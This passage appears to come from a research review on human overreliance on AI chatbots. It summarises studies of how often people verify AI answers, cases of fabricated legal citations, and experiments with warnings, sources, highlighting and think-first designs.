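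People probably check AI answers less in everyday use than they did in Yazan and colleagues' survey. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew their visits were being logged and had a search button beside every answer. The researchers also dropped 32 of the original 231 participants, including people who accepted all six answers and finished in under five minutes. If none of the 32 visited a non-AI site, including them would raise the share of participants who never did from 32% to 41%. However, a few participants may have hidden some checking by using another browser window or deleting entries from their log.

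### Checking by habit

Most participants wrote that they checked on intuition, for instance when an answer sounded wrong. But they were no more likely to visit a non-AI site when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had used the most common misleading answer in the search results as each wrong answer, so it would not have sounded obviously wrong. The comparison also depends on the 54 people who checked some questions and not others, because those who checked all or none could not show a difference between right and wrong answers.

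Whether someone checked an answer depended mostly on the person. In the researchers' statistical model, about 90% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained was between people, and none of it was between questions. Someone who checks everything or nothing out of habit is not responding to either of the two triggers for skepticism that Blanchard and colleagues describe, which are signs in the answer and its type of content.

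People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer outside sites and were more likely to ask further questions of the chatbot whose answers they needed to check. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to check. However, they measured trust after the task. People who looked things up during the task had more chance to discover that half of the answers were wrong, so checking may have caused some of the distrust.

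Participants also rated how well they understood seven AI-related terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". Those who gave higher ratings did not check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found.

### Why visiting more sites didn't help

Even though participants could search the whole web, their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The number of non-AI sites they visited did not predict their accuracy in either case, and neither did whether they visited any.

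The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues wrote five of the six questions themselves and looked for subjects on which sources conflict. When asked which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil, the chatbot answered either Colombia, which is correct, or Venezuela, which is wrong. Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries ranked Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so it would have confirmed the wrong answer for a participant who checked there. Searching did help in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where most search results contained a correct answer.

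One question, which asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, had a disputable answer. The researchers marked 2009, for France, as correct and 2000 as wrong, although Estonia had given internet access a legal basis in 2000. They acknowledge that the answer depends on what counts as recognition. A participant who read carefully and chose 2000 would have lost the point.

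Participants may also have stopped looking too early. Many wrote that they looked for agreement between sources, and the chatbot's answer was the first one they saw. Yazan and colleagues think people treated a single matching page as enough confirmation. This is plausible, but the researchers did not record what the pages said, so they couldn't test it.

The analysis may hide some of the benefit of searching. The statistical model also included participants' ratings, given after they answered, of how hard each question was for the chatbot. Someone who looked up the answer and found the chatbot wrong would naturally rate the question as hard for it. The model would then attribute the improvement from searching to the rating. The experiment shows that web access didn't protect people from wrong answers, but it is therefore weaker evidence that their searches were useless.

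Participants who generally consulted other AI tools more were also more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than they usually did. Perhaps people who tend to consult several AI tools are also better at this kind of question.

### Familiarity, warmth and agreement

The next table shows which factors were associated with choosing the chatbot's answer. Each figure, calculated from the study's models, shows how many times a factor multiplied the odds of agreeing with the chatbot. A figure above 1 means agreement was more likely. For every factor except warmth, the figure compares cases one standard deviation apart. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically reliable.

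| Factor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| More familiar with the topic | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Question seemed harder for the chatbot | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 1.93* | 2.05 |
| More non-AI sites visited | 0.87* | 1.12* |
| More AI sites visited | 1.70 | 0.85* |

A factor that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. Only visits to AI sites fit that pattern. Trust, familiarity and warmth were associated with more agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so they affected response bias much more than discrimination.

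People who felt more familiar with a topic made more errors when the chatbot was wrong. Average familiarity was only about 2 out of 7, so they were not experts. A little knowledge may make a plausible error easier to accept. For example, many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, and they would recognise that answer without noticing that the question was about man-eaters. However, participants rated their familiarity after answering, so accepting an answer may have made the topic seem more familiar.

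The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (a log-odds difference of 0.72). A person with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9 times as high.

Warmth seems to have made people more inclined to agree with answers, whether right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and only just missed the usual threshold.

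Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided. Four held it against the chatbot, and three said it was a reason to trust it. Participants weren't asked about tone, and each saw only one style, so the others' silence doesn't mean they would have denied the effect. But a survey about what influenced people would probably have missed it. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how often people checked, so a log of visits would not have shown the difference either.

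The experiment also found underreliance. When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they became much less likely to choose its answer, even when it was right. Across all six questions, these doubts were associated with slightly lower accuracy, so they seem to have prevented more right answers than they produced. In written replies, 31 people said they distrust chatbots by default, compared with 19 who trust them by default.

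Yazan and colleagues also count it as underreliance when people who distrust AI look up every answer and always prefer what they find on the web. Always preferring the web can lead someone to reject a right answer, but checking by itself takes only time, and checking every answer was reasonable when half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

### Researchers checking their own work

Academic researchers have more practice than most people at judging sources. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 of them (11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers) as they used AI tools for their own research. Each shared a screen and thought aloud for half an hour while working on a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. They didn't know until the interview afterwards that the study was about checking.

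Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful. Six noticed or reported inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One of the six saw that ChatGPT had written GPT-4 where the paper said GPT-4V, and let it pass because the difference didn't matter for her purpose. She did check where the paper's data came from, which was what she needed to know. Her choices roughly follow the cost-of-checking rule.

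Another common decision was to put off checking. Six participants said they would verify the information when they used it in a thesis, paper or other work. The sessions ended before then, so the recordings don't show whether they did, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that the moment may never come. Postponement could explain part of the gap between stated and recorded checking. People who say they always verify may sincerely mean that they will do so before they use the information. Their survey answers will then include checks made too late for a single-session log to record, as well as checks they never make.

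The researchers also tended to check what they already knew. When they asked for a summary of a familiar paper, they might go back to the original if the summary conflicted with their memory. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, even though they were less likely to notice errors in them. They might also stop after one successful check. A participant who received four quotations looked up the second, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and didn't look up the others.

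Some of the checks people made failed. Participants searched a paper for a phrase from the AI's answer and couldn't find it because the AI had reworded the text. Two followed links that led to missing or different pages. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in proper academic format. Another, who was not looking for reviews, discarded a possibly useful paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

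These researchers varied their checking with the task, whereas Yazan and colleagues' participants mostly stuck to a habit. The tasks may explain the difference, since the researchers chose work that mattered to them in different degrees, while the six quiz questions were all worth 10 pence. A study of 16 people is too small to settle this, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also missed most quick decisions not to check, because participants didn't voice them.

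### Clicks on the sources of AI summaries

Records from everyday use avoid some of these problems, because nobody sets a task or asks for a commentary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary above the results. The summaries had a median length of 67 words, and 88% of them cited at least three sources.

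| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

In the remaining cases, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't among the links. The figures don't show how much the summaries reduced clicking, because summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than others. They accompanied 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a single word may want to reach a company's website, and will click on its link whether or not there is a summary.

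Pew Research Center also had to reconstruct what people saw by running the searches again in April, when some would have produced a different summary or none. It collected only the first three sources in each summary, so it could have counted a click on a fourth as leaving for an unrelated site.

In the surveys of workers, between 35% and 40% said they always verify AI answers, but people clicked any link after only 9% of the summaries. Part of the difference must come from the setting. People can sincerely say they verify everything at work and still accept Google's answer about the running time of a film, because checking it would seldom be worth the time.

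Clicks on cited sources are also a poor measure of checking. Yazan and colleagues instructed their chatbot to supply links with every answer, but those links made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened, or roughly 20 out of 2,000. Two-thirds of participants visited outside sites, but those who checked nearly always found their own pages, so counting only clicks on the chatbot's links would have missed almost all of these visits. Google users can also check a summary without clicking a source, by comparing it with the search results below, running a second search or asking someone. Those who do click may want to read more rather than check the summary.

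### Questions and doubts inside a conversation

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), where "fluency" means skill at using AI, analysed 9,830 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. Another Claude model classified each conversation by which of 11 behaviors the user showed, such as stating a goal or checking facts. Three of these behaviors involve evaluating what Claude wrote. The table gives them separately for conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", meaning a document, program, interactive tool or similar product.

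| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Noticed that context might be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Users who got a finished product gave more instructions but evaluated the result less. This is surprising because they were also more likely to refine Claude's work, and across all conversations, users questioned its reasoning in 18% of those with refinement and 3% of those without.

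Anthropic suggests that a polished product may look as if it needs no more checking, which would extend the effect of fluent prose to documents and software. It also offers the less worrying explanations that accuracy may matter less in designing a web page than in a legal analysis, and that people can test a program by running it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the conversations with artifacts differed from the others in subject and purpose.

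The 8.7% is a share of all conversations, including those that contained no fact worth checking, so it doesn't show how many users check. It also excludes checking done outside the chat, such as looking up a claim in another tab or comparing it with what the user already knew. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message, but most of the group opened other pages. Much of their checking would not have appeared in the chat logs.

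Anthropic's sample could also make users look more careful than they are. It included only conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded people who asked one question, took the answer and left. The sample probably also contained many early adopters. Asking Claude about its own claim is also a weak check. The index is therefore most useful for comparing kinds of conversation, or the same kind over time, as Anthropic plans to do.

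### Invented citations in court

Court decisions record some of the times checking failed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

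The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They filed a document that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the airline challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

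A search of court records would expose an invented case, and a party who cites one risks a fine or the loss of the case. Under the rule of weighing the effort of checking against the harm from an error, looking it up would nearly always be worthwhile. However, Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves. They may not know that chatbots invent cases or where to look for real ones. Lawyers have less excuse, though the database doesn't show how many of them skipped the check and how many checked poorly.

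A record of invented citations caught in court can't show how often people check, because it doesn't count the filings in which someone used AI and got the citations right. It also misses the invented cases that lawyers find and delete from their drafts, and those that both the opponent and the judge overlook. Courts are probably better than most places at exposing such errors, since the other side has a reason to look for them, while nobody has the same incentive to check a figure in an office report.

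Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The number has also fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert's article appeared. The recent figures are likely to rise because Charlotin still seems to be finding older cases. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly counts suggest that only about 700 of them date from that period.

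He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers' use of AI doesn't seem to have fallen. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More careful checking could also have contributed, but if the models invented fewer citations, fewer would reach judges even if people checked no more than before.

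## Which interventions change reliance

Testing remedies for overreliance also tests explanations for it. If people accept false answers because it doesn't occur to them that a chatbot can be wrong, a reminder should help. If checking takes too much effort, making it easier should help. If people can't tell which part of an answer is doubtful, marking that part should help. But a remedy that makes people accept fewer false answers may also make them accept fewer true ones.

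### General warnings

OpenAI displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

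The students already rejected about 85% of the advice without the notice, so the notice could not have made them much more cautious. The estimate is also imprecise, since the odds of changing a diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from half as high to two and a half times as high with the notice. Because the researchers designed each case to fit both diagnoses, the results can't show whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad.

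Warnings can also fail, partly because people overlook them. In a German online experiment, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Telling participants that the source and quality of the chatbot's data were unknown did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received this information. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention isn't the whole explanation. Because the answers were correct, a drop in their credibility would not have been an improvement.

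*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's notice with a fuller explanation. The researchers had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 US adults, some participants saw the notice after the article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims.

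The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but neither it nor the notice significantly reduced the article's influence on their views. The article was also about as influential when its byline named a human author. People seem to have responded to its arguments more than its source, which would explain why distrust of the source made little difference.

In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence, and the correction and the passage together removed it. However, a correction has to come from someone who knows what is wrong, and a person reading a new chatbot answer usually has nobody to provide one.

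Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had more success with a reminder. About 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right about half the time on the logic questions.

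One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the AI might not know the user's circumstances. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument for an answer but not the answer itself. The table covers the logic questions on which the participant and the AI initially disagreed. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are calculated from the other columns.

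| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With the reminder, people followed wrong advice less often and did not reject correct advice more often. This may be a chance result. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice, and only this one was statistically significant, and only barely. The reminder did not have the same benefit for the jars.

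If the effect is real, it may depend on the task. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so participants could check the advice only by thinking again. Rethinking can expose a mistake in a logic question, but not a wrong date or an invented statistic. Nahar and colleagues' warning beside answers about general knowledge made people only a little better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

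Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest interventions for organisations to use, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. These warnings don't identify which answers to check, and they may not give users new information, since 82% of Ryser and colleagues' respondents already knew about hallucinations. If users weigh the effort of checking against the chance of an error, a warning that doesn't change their estimate of the error rate shouldn't lead them to check more.

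Tech Policy Press's *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* is more optimistic, citing studies in which short explanations of how AI works, reminders that it makes errors and prompts to think about accuracy reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But those figures don't show what happened to belief in true statements, which would also fall if the interventions only made people warier in general.

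There is some evidence that warnings and labels can make people doubt true information. *Echoes of Doubt*, a paper on AI literacy, notes that warnings can lead people to classify true information as false. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people judged headlines less accurate when they were labelled as AI-written, whether or not the headlines were true.

A disclaimer may not protect the organisation that posts it. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also point out that an organisation may advertise its chatbot as reliable while warning people not to rely on it.

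### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people rely on an answer. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine of those.

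Participants then answered the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, so their accuracy changed little, but they became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

Sources seemed more useful. In 11 cases, participants got the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. For example, ChatGPT gave the wrong answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board because it used the wrong board size. One participant first accepted the answer, then found the mistake by checking the sources.

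Kim and colleagues followed this with an experiment in which 308 US adults answered eight yes-or-no questions using responses from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches, and did not find out whether they had answered correctly. The last two columns are again calculated from the others.

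| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The negative d′ values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

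Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, so they mainly made people more accepting. They also made people feel they knew enough. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 28% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer included an explanation, compared with 65% if it didn't.

In a study of 111 medical students, misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

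Adding sources to answers helped people tell right ones from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People also took about 30 seconds longer on each wrong answer and 11 seconds longer on each right one.

Links had a limited benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiment, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Liao and Sundar found similar reluctance when they offered people a one-click verification tool. In Kim's experiment, participants agreed with 63% of wrong answers when they opened a source, compared with 76% when they had links but didn't open any. They also agreed with more right answers when they opened a source (82% against 75%). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. But even they usually agreed with wrong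 answers, although the researchers had found the sources relevant and mostly accurate.

Some participants treated the links themselves as evidence. One called missing links "a red flag", and 29 said they had answered differently from Theta because its answer had no sources. The researchers had assigned the links at random, so answers without them were no more likely to be wrong. In everyday use, the cited page often doesn't back up the answer, as Oumi found with Google's AI summaries, so treating links as evidence would make unsupported answers more convincing.

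Whether removing explanations helps people answer correctly depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In this experiment, people rejected the most wrong answers when they saw sources alone. But if they behaved the same way with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would answer 69% of questions correctly with sources alone and 74% with sources and explanations. Sources alone would be better only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

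An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting the answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share about half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The 70% figure comes from only three questions. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

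Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. That would help readers who overlook them, but it wouldn't catch errors that are consistent with the rest of the answer.

### Marking doubtful passages

Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer reduces how much a reader has to check. HILL, an early tool, did this for ChatGPT's answers. Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) concluded that HILL made users more cautious, but their evidence from users came from a survey of 17 people and five interviews, which could not show whether people became better at telling true statements from false ones.

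Later experiments on highlighting had mixed results. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, highlighting uncertain figures roughly doubled the share of people who made the right choice. Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, which mostly made people more cautious. On the logic questions, people followed 18 percentage points less of the wrong advice, but also 14 points less of the right advice. Highlighting would therefore improve decisions about whether to take the advice only if less than about 56% of the advice people disagreed with was right.

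The type of information may explain the difference. In the car experiment, the highlighting drew attention to a figure that people could ask about again. In a logical argument, a word may have a low probability simply because the model could have phrased the point differently. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) used more meaningful highlights in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI answers into which the researchers had inserted errors. Participants could open the documents to check. A detector based on GPT-5 flagged sentences that the documents contradicted or didn't support, and the researchers displayed its results in several ways.

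| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78% |
| One color for all flagged sentences | 84% |
| Different colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 88% |
| Different colors, with short explanations | 87% |

Participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, so they preferred the version with explanations, although it did not improve their scores further. With explanations, they opened the documents less often, about nine times per 20 answers instead of 12. Some may have read the explanation instead of the source, but the evidence for this is weak. What people thought helped was still fairly close to what did help, since they correctly preferred any highlighting to none.

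The quiz scores combine the benefit of avoiding errors with any harm from doubting sound sentences, so we can't calculate separate rates of overreliance and underreliance from them. The detector was also unusually accurate, perhaps because the same model had written the material. It flagged all 104 false sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. In another test, the researchers reversed the labels on some answers. People answered 79% of the questions about those answers correctly, compared with 90% when the labels were right, though the two percentages come from different questions.

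Even a detector this good would raise more false alarms in everyday use. In the experiment, 85% of the flagged sentences were false. If only 1% of a chatbot's sentences were false, the same detector would flag 10 false sentences and about 38 true ones in every thousand. Users who rejected every flagged sentence would mostly be rejecting true ones, although checking 48 sentences is still much less work than checking a thousand.

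### Making people think first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they take advice, for example by delaying it or withholding a direct recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on people making nutrition decisions with an AI's suggestions and found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better.

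Bo and colleagues later tested this idea with a chatbot that gave advice without stating an answer. On the logic questions, people followed 37% of the wrong advice instead of 56%, and 58% of the right advice instead of 66%. They may also have been better at telling right advice from wrong, but the evidence was not statistically reliable.

In the jar experiment, the researchers left out the last step of the AI's calculation, so participants had to work out its estimate themselves. The share of people who moved their own estimate at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. People followed the advice less often but were no better at telling good advice from bad, since d′, which measures that ability, was about 0.3 both times. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken on their first answer. Many probably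 found that working out the AI's estimate wasn't worth the effort.

Everyone in the experiment had to answer alone before seeing any advice, which is one way to make people think first. People who saw ordinary advice still switched to more than half of the wrong answers on the logic questions. No group saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell whether answering first reduced overreliance. Answering first did not make people's confidence a good guide to whether they had decided correctly, since confidence on the logic questions rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

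Too little thought is probably not the only reason people overrely. If it were, these designs should have improved discrimination on both tasks. Extra thought helps most when it can expose the error, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where participants did better with payment and feedback. Someone who has to guess the number of jellybeans or has never heard of a cited paper needs more information.

### Teaching people where AI fails

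A description of a system's typical failures can provide some of that information. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They aimed to keep each description simple, focus on common or serious failures, and help people decide when to reject the AI's output and what to replace it with.

Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three areas, though there is little other evidence. A description gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others, which a general warning does not. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make people more likely to try to check an answer and that descriptions make the check more likely to succeed, but nobody has tested this directly.

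Chatbots are harder to describe than specialised systems, because people use them for almost anything and developers keep changing the models. An old warning about nonexistent references wouldn't help users spot the overclaims that Illingworth now mostly finds. Users also can't be expected to work out the weak points themselves, since research on knowledge workers suggests, according to Blanchard and colleagues, that even experts may struggle to identify the tasks AI does badly.

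Longer training doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

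The course may still have reduced the damage from the errors. To find out, researchers would have to assign some physicians to the course and others to no course, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, a course that only taught physicians to distrust AI could look like a success.
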